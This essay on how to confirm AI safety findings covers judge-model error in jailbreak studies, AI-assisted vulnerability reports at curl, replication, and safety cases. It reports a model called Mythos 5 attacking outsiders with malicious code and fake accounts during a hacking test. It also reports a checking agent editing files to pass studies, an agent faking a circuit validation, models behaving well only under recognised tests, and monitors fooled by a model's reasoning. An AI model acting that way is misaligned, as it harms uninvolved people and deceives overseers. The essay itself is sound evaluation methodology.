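The judge's own confidence was no help. It averaged 0.99, although the judge disagreed with the experts on 13% of the sample.

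### Correcting an observed success rate

The judge flagged 933 of the 1,440 replies, a success rate of 64.8%. The formula for estimating a base rate from the share of flagged cases can correct this figure. With a sensitivity of 0.867 and a false-positive rate of 0.133:

corrected rate = (0.648 − 0.133) / (0.867 − 0.133) = 0.70

So about 1,010 of the attacks probably succeeded. At the judge's estimated error rates, it would flag about 876 of those and 57 of the 430 failures, which adds up to the observed 933. Those error rates come from 270 replies, and taking both at the ends of their 95% intervals gives corrected success rates from 62% to 78%.

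Said and Sani call their success rates conservative lower bounds because the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. That holds for the overall rate but not for every condition. With these error rates, the misses and false flags cancel out at an observed rate of 50%. Below that, the true rate is lower than the observed one. In the condition where Claude Opus 4.5 did best, the judge recorded success in 23% of attempts, which the formula corrects to 14%.

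*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a simpler correction that multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision. This gives the share of attempts that were both flagged and genuine. It removes false positives but ignores misses, so it can only lower the observed rate and is useful as a lower limit. For Said and Sani's figures, it would give 61%, while the better estimate is 70%.

Both corrections assume that the judge errs equally often in every condition, and the leaderboard's table shows how wrong that assumption can be. A judge may also rate models from its own family more leniently. On a subset of 150 replies, Said and Sani's Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% of them safe. The two judges gave Claude the same score. Such a bias would produce this pattern, but the difference is only four replies if the subset was divided equally among the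 three models.

Judge errors can also change whether an attack passes a threshold. The leaderboard's final test uses 72 requests per area, and a universal jailbreak has to succeed on at least 54. Suppose an attack in biology worked every time, but the judge had an independent one-in-three chance of missing each success. The judge would count 48 successes on average, and the attack would reach 54 only about 8% of the time. Random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology against any of the four newest models. Strong safeguards may explain this, but a judge with that miss rate could also have hidden universal jailbreaks. Attacks designed by an expert passed the threshold ten times in biology against the older Grok 4.3, so it can be reached.

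Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their judge probably missed some jailbreaks and argue that this doesn't change the comparison between models. That seems reasonable for the overall ranking, but confirming a count of zero jailbreaks in biology requires people to read a sample of the replies the judge rejected.

### Why the judge that guided a search can't certify its result

Many automated red-teaming systems use a judge during the search as well as at the end. They try many inputs, then keep and further develop the ones the judge scores highest. This process finds both inputs that draw out harmful replies and inputs that draw out harmless replies the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The judge can't separate the two because it gave both high scores.

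Repetition alone also creates false successes, as in any long search. If a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 100 failed attempts. Running the same input again usually exposes this kind of error.

If the search has found a kind of reply that the judge consistently misclassifies as a jailbreak, a rerun will produce the same error, and the false jailbreak will look repeatable. Someone has to check the replies using evidence that the search didn't use.

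*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack. People rated only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the 22% to the harmless replies, but its counts and distribution of ratings show that the two percentages are reversed.) In one comparison, correcting for the judge's errors moved the attack that depended most on repeated attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. People's ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the searches progressed, so further optimization didn't reliably produce more harmful replies.

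Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of these replies. On replies from one Llama model, for example, one judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. It is too strong to conclude, as the paper does, that judges are barely better than a coin flip. Every reply in the set had already been flagged once, so the obvious refusals that judges handle easily were missing. The judges were also older open models, and the leaderboard's judge made far fewer false-positive errors. The results do show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is a poor predictor of its accuracy on replies that a search has selected.

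Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge that was right 54% of the time overall was right only 17% of the time on replies that all the others had misjudged. These are the shared errors described earlier, and here the search selects for them.

To confirm such a result, the tester should stop changing the attack, run it on requests that the search never used, and have people label the replies without knowing which attack or model produced them. The replies they label should include ordinary refusals and harmless answers. If there are too many replies for people to label, a judge that took no part in the search can label the rest, provided people have measured its errors on a sample of these replies. The coin-flip paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies for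 each request instead of stopping at the first, since a single flag may easily be false.

### What else a jailbreak report has to establish

Judging one reply correctly shows only that the model gave that reply once. The report also needs a success rate from repeated runs on a named version of the model, and from many different requests if it claims that the attack works broadly. Timm and colleagues calculate that if an attack's true success rate is 85%, a tester needs 103 attempts to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is above 75%.

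Evaluators should also send the model the same requests without the attack. If the model answers them, the attack has not bypassed any safeguard. Timm and colleagues ran this baseline and asked each model whether the requests were harmful. For almost every request in the two areas where experts had disagreed most about harmfulness, every model answered yes and refused the request without the jailbreak.

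Confirming that a reply would help someone do harm is harder. The leaderboard's labelers weren't specialists in weapons or biology. They checked that a reply was detailed and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, but not whether it was correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a looser standard, counting a reply as harmful if the model attempted to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Both standards are suitable for measuring whether safeguards hold, but neither supports a claim that the model gave someone dangerous new abilities. That claim requires a specialist who can judge the reply's accuracy and compare it with what is already easy to find.

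Earlier research had found that jailbroken models give worse answers, which would have made many jailbreaks less dangerous than they looked. Timm and colleagues cite newer work showing that this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

Finally, the report should identify the system that failed. A model accessed through a programming interface may have different filters and instructions from the same model in a consumer app, and an agent with tools may behave differently again. Timm and colleagues tested hosted models through the companies' own interfaces, so their results reflect whatever safeguards the companies applied there. They didn't test agents. Anyone claiming that a particular product is affected has to repeat the test on that product, then privately send the developer the exact input and reply.

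### From a crash to a confirmed vulnerability

Software reports usually come with a reproducer, a script or input that is supposed to trigger the flaw. The tester should first run it on a fresh copy of the released program, on a machine the agent hasn't used, because an agent that has worked on a program for hours may have changed a setting or built a version with a safety check turned off. If the report includes a fix, the tester should apply it and run the reproducer again. If the program still fails, that suggests the diagnosis is wrong or the fix is incomplete.

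Next, the tester has to find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. A reproducer might call an internal function with a value that the rest of the program never passes to it. The crash would be real, but no attacker could cause it. The tester should start from something an attacker controls, such as a downloaded file or a reply from a hostile server, and trace it to the faulty code.

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system called MDASH to search the core of the Linux operating system and sent its developers 59 bug reports. These led to 38 accepted fixes and 33 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. For eight flaws, the researchers demonstrated an exploit that gave an ordinary local user full control of the machine. An accepted fix is good evidence that the code was faulty, but only a working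 exploit shows what an attacker could do with it. A flaw with no known exploit isn't necessarily harmless, since it may be that nobody has built one.

A reachable bug is a vulnerability only if it lets someone do something the program is supposed to prevent, such as reading another user's data. Whether it does depends on what the program is meant to guarantee and how people use it, which its maintainers usually know better than an outside investigator.

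Duplicate findings must also be removed. Several people may find the same flaw by running the same tool on the same code, and one faulty line can cause many different crashes. A useful test is whether one fix stops all the crashes. Counting them separately would exaggerate both the number of flaws and the investigator's success rate.

Some systems now automate much of this. InfoQ (2026) describes how MDASH uses separate agents to scan code, debate findings, validate them, remove duplicates and attempt exploits. Microsoft reports that the system found 96% of past confirmed vulnerabilities in one Windows component and 100% in another. These figures measure only its sensitivity to known flaws, not how many of its reports on new code are false.

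So a person still has to review what remains. At curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data, seven experienced maintainers did this in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that they assess the claim, question the reporter, test the reproducer and agree on a severity. They also write a first patch, partly to check that they understand the problem. A single report can take from hours to several days.

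Their verdicts can change too. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of April 18, 2026 that he had confirmed a vulnerability that Friday and then downgraded it to "just a bug". The project's labels are now public, and Stenberg promises to reassess an issue if someone argues reasonably and convincingly against its label.

### How curl's false reports changed

curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, and volunteers and companies have searched its code for decades. Its records show how the typical error in AI-assisted reports has changed.

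The early problem was fabricated reports. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes a polite, confident report about a function that doesn't exist. The crash never happened, and the debugger session offered as proof was invented. Running a reproducer quickly exposes such a report, but reviewing so many of them wore out the maintainers. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities and left HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports.

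It returned to HackerOne in March, and the fabricated reports did not return with it. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all with help from AI, and that 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. That share matched or slightly exceeded the one in 2024, before the wave of AI reports. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so the timing doesn't show which change mattered more.

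Most of the remaining reports, about 43% of all vulnerability reports earlier in 2026, described a real bug that had no security impact. In his slides, Stenberg describes the tools as "great at finding bugs" but weak at understanding security context. One security engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models, and produced 22 issues. In *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, Stenberg reported that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

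A larger batch arrived in November. Anthropic offers important open-source projects a free scanning service called OSS-Scanner, and a curl maintainer had signed up. As Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Each came with a written report and a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

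| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 (11%) |
| Bug without security impact | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (7%) |
| Completely wrong | 1 (2%) |

The precision therefore depends on whether the findings are judged as bugs or as vulnerabilities. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities. Of these, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. Those 5 included the only finding the service had rated medium, which the maintainers lowered to low. Stenberg notes that 11% is below the year's average, but with 45 findings the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 24%, so the difference may be chance. The share of plain bugs is too far above 43% for chance to explain.

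In the completely wrong finding, the service's patch would have replaced safe code with code containing the vulnerability that the report warned about. An automated system that accepted every patch with a plausible explanation would have made curl less secure.

A batch like this also gives little evidence of what the scanner missed. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found one vulnerability in curl. AISLE (2026), which sells a competing analyzer, later reported finding six more. AISLE has an interest in the comparison, but the six appear in the public catalog, so the first scan's single result wasn't evidence that curl had only one flaw left.

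Better reports haven't reduced the maintainers' work. A fabricated report can be dismissed quickly once it has been checked, but an accurate one takes longer because someone has to decide whether the bug matters. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an estimate from the security company Contrast Security for one large business application. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

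By October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the suggestion that the project ignore AI-assisted reports, because they are typically accurate, if wordy. Instead, the project began asking people to submit reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, while high and critical reports stay private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly recognizable as less than high severity, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). Attackers can read the public reports too, so the policy gives up some secrecy about minor flaws in return for more reviewers.

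### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft tried making the sender of a bug report responsible for checking it. In a pilot described in GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a trial in which Microsoft and GitHub suggest fixes to open-source maintainers. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Before the maintainers received anything, seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project.

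By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of the fixes had appeared in official releases. The other 44 may have been waiting for attention, so 56% is a minimum for the share of reports that led to a fix, not an estimate of precision. The 99 reports were what remained of thousands of findings. The discarded findings included duplicates, and the published figures don't separate those from errors, so they don't show how many findings were false.

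The pilot shifts the work of checking reports from maintainers to researchers. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that it used to take 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck, because fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. The approach works only if someone supplies the reviewers. Seven researchers covered six projects, and far more projects are receiving AI reports.

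### What carries over to findings about models

The questions maintainers ask about software also apply to a report that a model can be jailbroken or behaves badly, but the available tests differ.

| Question | Software | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it happen again? | Run the reproducer on a fresh copy | Run the exact input many times on the same version and report the rate |
| Can an outsider cause it? | Start from data an attacker controls | Use only the access that the supposed attacker or user would have |
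| Does it matter? | Compare it with what the program promises | Compare it with the developer's written policy and have a specialist assess the harm |
| Is it a duplicate? | See whether one fix removes both | Compare the inputs and the failures they cause |
| Is the diagnosis right? | Apply the fix and rerun | Change the suspected cause and rerun, with controls |

It is easy to overlook what access a behavior requires. If it appears only when an auditing agent steers the model or writes the start of its reply, a customer typing into an app can't exploit it. Similarly, an outsider can't exploit a crash in a function that only the program itself can reach.

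curl's experience also suggests separating the observation from its classification. "The model gave this reply in 31 of 100 runs" can be right even if "the model is dangerous" is wrong, much as 36 of OSS-Scanner's findings were real bugs with the wrong label. A developer who receives both claims in one sentence may dismiss the first because the second is exaggerated. Reporting them separately also allows separate error rates, one for whether the behavior occurs and one for whether it matters.

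Duplicates are harder to recognize in models than in software. Two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness, but there is seldom a single line of code to fix. When Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of breaking a model, they give less weight to successful attacks that share most of their components. This overlap is only a rough guide, since similar inputs can work for different reasons, but using it is better than counting 63 variations as 63 independent faults.

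A successful fix is weaker evidence for the diagnosis in a model than in ordinary software. A software patch can be limited to one line, so if the crash disappears, the diagnosis is probably right. Retraining a model changes many behaviors at once, and a new filter may block the reported wording without fixing the cause. After retraining or adding a filter, the developer should test reworded versions of the attack and harmless requests on the same subject. If the model now refuses the harmless requests as well, the fix may have worked by making it refuse the whole subject.

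Some findings about models can be confirmed by running a test, if the tester designs the task so that the harm leaves a trace. A tester can check whether an assistant leaks confidential text by putting a random string in that text and searching the replies for it. The tester can check whether a coding agent deletes files without permission by giving it a disposable computer and inspecting the disk afterwards. Neither check needs a judge model or depends on how the reply sounds. The results cover only the situation that the tester built, and the string search would miss a leak in another form, such as a paraphrase.

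Persuasion, dangerous advice or deception in conversation may not leave such a trace. In that case, the closest equivalent to a reproducer is a package that lets someone else repeat the judgment. It contains the exact inputs and model version, all the replies including the failures, the labeling instructions, and the judge's error counts on the same kind of reply.

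## Replication and the evidence a safety claim needs

Sharing the inputs, replies and labeling instructions lets someone else repeat a judgment. How much the repetition adds depends on who does it and what they change. An agent that reruns its own script and gets the same number shows only that the script still works.

### Three kinds of replication

| What happens | Errors it can catch | Errors it will probably repeat |
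|---|---|---|
| Someone reruns the same code | Missing files, invented numbers, results that depend on one lucky run | A wrong measure, hand-picked examples, a bug that doesn't cause a crash |
| A new agent redoes the study from the plan, without the report | Undisclosed choices, steps that the investigator claimed but never ran | A flawed plan, blind spots that both agents share |
| Other people study the question with another method | Faults in the plan, the tools or the judge model | Faults in anything the two studies share, such as a test scenario |

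*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent that claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on the agent's own input list. The code runs without errors and gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it would seem to confirm the claim. A new agent that tried to validate the circuit from the plan would probably notice that the first agent had never tested it.

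Replication by different people is rare, but there was a good example in 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst incident, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested, so two teams can replicate a behavior without settling its explanation.

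### MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability studies by running their code. MechEvalAgent needs the study's plan, code, data and report, and works through a yes-or-no checklist in three parts:

- Coherence. Do the plan, code, results and conclusions match? Is the effect large enough to matter, and does the report state its uncertainty?
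- Reproducibility. Does each block of code run and compute what it should? The same model then repeats the study in a fresh session without seeing the report, and a separate agent checks whether the new numbers are within 5% of the old ones.
- Generalizability. Does the finding hold for another model or for new data? The agent gets three tries to find a suitable case, and one success is enough.

The researchers tried MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. Agents produced 20 of them, ten by repeating published work and ten by exploring open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false, because a crashed block of code counts as a failure even if the next block fixes it, and an item counts as failed if MechEvalAgent failed it in any of three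 runs.

Some failures undermined the agents' conclusions. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported its circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, although the circuit alone scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. Another agent claimed to have found the components that recognize unanswerable questions, but disabling them had 0.73 times the effect of disabling random ones.

Three of the researchers applied the same checklist by hand, with one person per study, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of those and reported 51 more. Of the 138 problems reported in total, the agent reported 86% and the people 63%. The comparison favors the agent because it had three attempts at each study, and nobody counted how many of its 51 additional problems were real. The researchers rated the agent's judgments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were rating their own system and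 could see its reasons as they did so.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both the people and the agent missed. The agent caught 77% of the problems that people found. If it caught 77% of all problems, there were about 153 in total, and both missed 15 of them. The true number missed is probably higher, because a problem that is hard for a person to see is often hard for an agent too.

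When the researchers took away the code, or the ability to run it, the AI reviewer's agreement with people fell from above 80% to about 45%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no checklist would give 50%. An AI reviewer that reads only the report is therefore close to useless for this purpose, at least on these studies.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the study's files to justify a pass, and it tended to avoid negative verdicts. Stricter prompts and restricted file access mostly stopped the editing. It also missed a misleading number that a person caught. An agent had reported a neuron's effect across several multilingual tasks using the result from translation alone. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent.

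### Replicating blind and choosing what to check

A replicator who knows the expected answer may stop looking after finding it. Hiding the report helps, but notebooks often store old results beneath the code, so someone has to delete those too. They can also add a few decoys, such as the same study with shuffled labels. If the replicator confirms the decoys, its other confirmations are weak evidence. A third party or a short script should then compare the results.

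The test for whether a replication matches should account for sampling error, which the 5% rule ignores. In one study of how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 and the replication found 0.72, so the study failed under that rule. But the agent had used only the first 20 examples. If this was an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error was about 0.13, and a gap of 0.06 is well within sampling error. The real fault was that the agent didn't disclose that it had used so few examples, which the replication exposed by using the whole dataset.

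Even fast checks can't cover every report. Suppose a team has 1,000 reports and time to check 100. It could check the 40 that would change a decision if true, then 60 drawn at random from the other 960. If 45 of those 60 are correct, the estimated precision for the 960 is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 85%. The 900 unchecked reports then probably include between 135 and 340 false ones. Because the team doesn't know which ones are false, it can look for patterns across the 900 but shouldn't cite any one of them as a finding. If the reports come from several agents or concern different kinds of fault, the team should sample each group separately, because an overall average can hide a group that is mostly wrong.

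### A scale for confirmation

The five grades below match the strength of the evidence to the decision it can support.

| Grade | What it requires | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed report | An investigator's claim | Opening an investigation, saving the logs |
| Reproduced | Someone else repeats the exact case and sees the same behavior | Adding a monitor, assigning people to the problem |
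| Confirmed on held-out data | New inputs, negative controls and a measured rate | Delaying a release |
| Supported by causal intervention | Changing the suspected cause changes the behavior, and matched controls don't | Changing the training data |
| Independently replicated | Other people reach the same result with another method | Supporting a published safety argument |

A developer needs stronger evidence to change the training data than to delay a release, because the right change depends on what caused the fault. If a model lies about test results, the developer can delay the release without knowing why it lies. But if the developer removes the wrong documents and retrains the model, it pays for a training run and the model still lies. A published safety argument needs the top grade of evidence because the developer benefits from the conclusion and most readers can't check it.

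The order isn't strict. A working exploit for a severe vulnerability can justify delaying a release as soon as someone reproduces it, and a different team may replicate a behavior before anyone finds its cause. A grade applies to a single claim, so a replicated behavior and its untested explanation need separate grades.

### Showing that a fault exists

One well-confirmed case is enough to show that a fault exists. For example, the AISI incident is enough to support the claim that Mythos 5 sometimes attacks people who have nothing to do with its task.

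The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The malicious code and fake accounts reached a real maintainer, which shows that such an attack can happen without relying on a judge model or a theory about the model's motives.

How often the behavior happens is a separate claim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%). Some of the nine were less serious than the fake accounts.

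AISI then collected new data. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in these copies too, even in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

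The conclusion could read: "Without cyber safeguards and with internet access, Mythos 5 sometimes attacks outsiders to complete a hacking task. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of one test, and attacks recurred in simulated copies." The evidence for this behavior gets the top grade, but it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask for a cyberattack.

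The explanation is weaker, and an earlier case shows why it should be graded separately. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking tests. It said the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, because their written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation but not the claim that the attacks had happened. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. If the belief had been driving the attack, weakening it should have had more effect.

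### Showing that a fault is absent

A clean audit or a search that finds nothing means little unless it would have caught a fault. Anthropic's search for more incidents, for example, missed one. Its July report drew on an AI search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

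Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The search found all four known incidents, but its sensitivity could still be as low as 47%, in which case it probably missed four or five more. The true sensitivity may be even lower, because Anthropic knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. Randomly checking the unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much. If people read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate would be 0.1%, which still allows for about 470,000 incidents.

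Planting fake incidents would be a better test. If the search found all 60 realistic fakes, its sensitivity to incidents like them would be at least 95%, and the expected number of missed incidents would be about 0.2. Someone would have to plant the fakes before the transcripts are collected. The July search failed because it left out a set of transcripts, and fakes added later wouldn't have revealed the omission.

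A search of past transcripts that finds no problems also doesn't show that a model is safe, because the situation that triggers the fault may never have come up. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. A developer who wants to claim that a new model won't attack outsiders therefore needs a test built for that fault. Except for Anthropic's own results, the numbers in this example are invented.

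1. The developer writes 100 different exercises that can't be solved within the rules and runs the new model once on each. It attacks no outsiders, so the upper limit on its attack rate in exercises like these is 3%.

2. Older models serve as positive controls. In Anthropic's simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If the 100 exercises also draw attacks from those models, they can detect the fault in its known form.

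3. To measure sensitivity to less obvious forms, the developer runs the same procedure on 20 test models with planted recklessness and 20 harmless ones. It flags 16 of the reckless models and 1 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity is 80%, with a lower limit of about 60%.

4. Suppose the developer initially saw a 10% chance that the new model had such a fault. After the clean result, the chance is about 2%, or 4% to 5% if sensitivity is only 60%.

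5. The developer looks at the four misses. All four are models trained to behave well whenever they recognize a test. The procedure caught none of these, so its clean result says almost nothing about that kind of fault.

The developer can report that it found no attacks in 100 exercises, and that its procedure detected 16 of 20 test models with this fault but none of the four that behave well only when they recognize a test. These results don't establish that the model is safe. Missing those four matters in practice, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far those results apply to the real world.

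### What developers publish

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objective, the argument, the evidence, and the scope, or the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper also requires the case to show that the outcome is safe, not just that the developer used the best available tests.

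Interpretability has a modest place in this literature. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers an argument in which researchers find the part of a model that represents whether it is safe to misbehave, turn it up and see whether the model behaves badly. The paper rates such arguments weak to moderate in practicality and moderate in strength at best, because it is hard to rule out that the tools have missed some of the model's reasoning. This problem weakens claims that something is absent from the model much more than claims that it is present. If the model misbehaves when researchers turn up that part, they have learned something even if their tools missed much of its reasoning.

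Developers hedge in similar ways. Anthropic labelled the interpretability work in its February 2026 sabotage risk report "exploratory". In its September investigation of the hacking incidents, the company wrote that interpretability evidence "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. This wording is about as strong as it should be, given the error rates of current tools.

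Publications are less clear about how much of an automated audit people checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the evaluations generated tens of thousands of transcripts and that experts read hundreds, chosen in various ways. If the experts had read 500 of 50,000 transcripts at random, and ten of the 50,000 contained a serious fault, they would have had about a 10% chance of seeing any of those ten. Reading the transcripts that an AI ranks as most suspicious works much better, but only if the AI detects the fault. The card's account of the human review gives no error rate for that ranking.

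The card also acknowledges thin coverage of very long tasks and multi-agent scenarios. It states that outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal tests, caught the recent incidents. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" as a result.

The card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, includes a stronger claim based on internal evidence. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The objection is sound. As in the blackmail example earlier, the claim remains an unconfirmed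 report on the scale above until someone tests it with an intervention.

Risk reports combine such evidence into a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. These lines of evidence overlap, so they justify less confidence than four independent ones would. For example, if current audits can't detect a certain fault, it would have gone unnoticed in earlier models as well as the new one.

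Outside reviewers have found significant problems in AI developers' risk reports and safety cases. In 2025, an internal team and METR each reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic and agreed with its estimate of the risk, but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for its review and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is much more critical, finding that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI-run research is very low. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise raised new concerns that affected which decisions the Google DeepMind safety case could support.

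Checking a developer's argument is not independent replication, because the developer chose the tests and the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* goes further, with its own pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outside review isn't yet routine, though. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that when Anthropic published its August report, the trust that can request an outside review hadn't done so.

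### Speed, AI checkers and precaution

Confirming every report by hand may be too slow. Bai and colleagues needed 2.2 hours on average to check a study, so checking 1,000 would take one person more than a year of full-time work. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on studies written by agents. Most reports don't need full confirmation, because nobody will act on them. A team can automate the reruns, have people check the few reports that could delay a release or appear in a safety case, and check only a sample of the rest. If there are too many high-stakes reports to check, the developer is making more high-stakes claims than it can support and should make fewer.

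A more ambitious answer is to let AI do all the checking. The 51 extra problems are the best argument for this, and an AI checker's attention doesn't lapse after many notebooks. But an AI checker, like a judge model, can share the errors of the model it checks. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the hacking incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. As with judge models, the remedies are to require evidence that a script can verify and to have people measure the checker's error rate, in this case on planted mistakes.

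Another risk of removing people is that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent even when no one involved understands them, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and list what they don't understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

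Human experts make mistakes too, as the faulty labels on published circuits showed. In the MechEvalAgent study, reviewers criticized an agent for switching to a larger model without justification, but the code showed that the agent had switched only because the first model failed to load. A person's approval therefore shouldn't count as proof. Human reviewers need the same controls as AI checkers, including planted errors and a second reviewer who can't see the first verdict. They are still worth having because they tend to make different mistakes from AI checkers. In the study, they found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed.

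The strongest objection to waiting for confirmation is that it can be dangerous. If a report of a severe fault has a 15% chance of being true, a one-week delay is worthwhile whenever the harm it would prevent is more than about seven times the harm it would cause. A fault that could let a model attack strangers easily meets that condition. An unconfirmed warning can therefore justify a precaution, especially one that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as restricting access or turning off a tool.

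But if every warning caused an open-ended delay, a developer that received ten a week would never release anything, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. Each precaution should come with a deadline and a specific test that will end or extend it. The developer should also describe the precaution as a response to a possible fault, not as proof of one.

Confirming findings before release can't replace monitoring the model afterwards. Anthropic gave its earlier model Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviors appeared only later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them live, and repeatedly deciding whether to continue. A developer can then act on a weak warning by pausing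 at the current stage while someone tests it.
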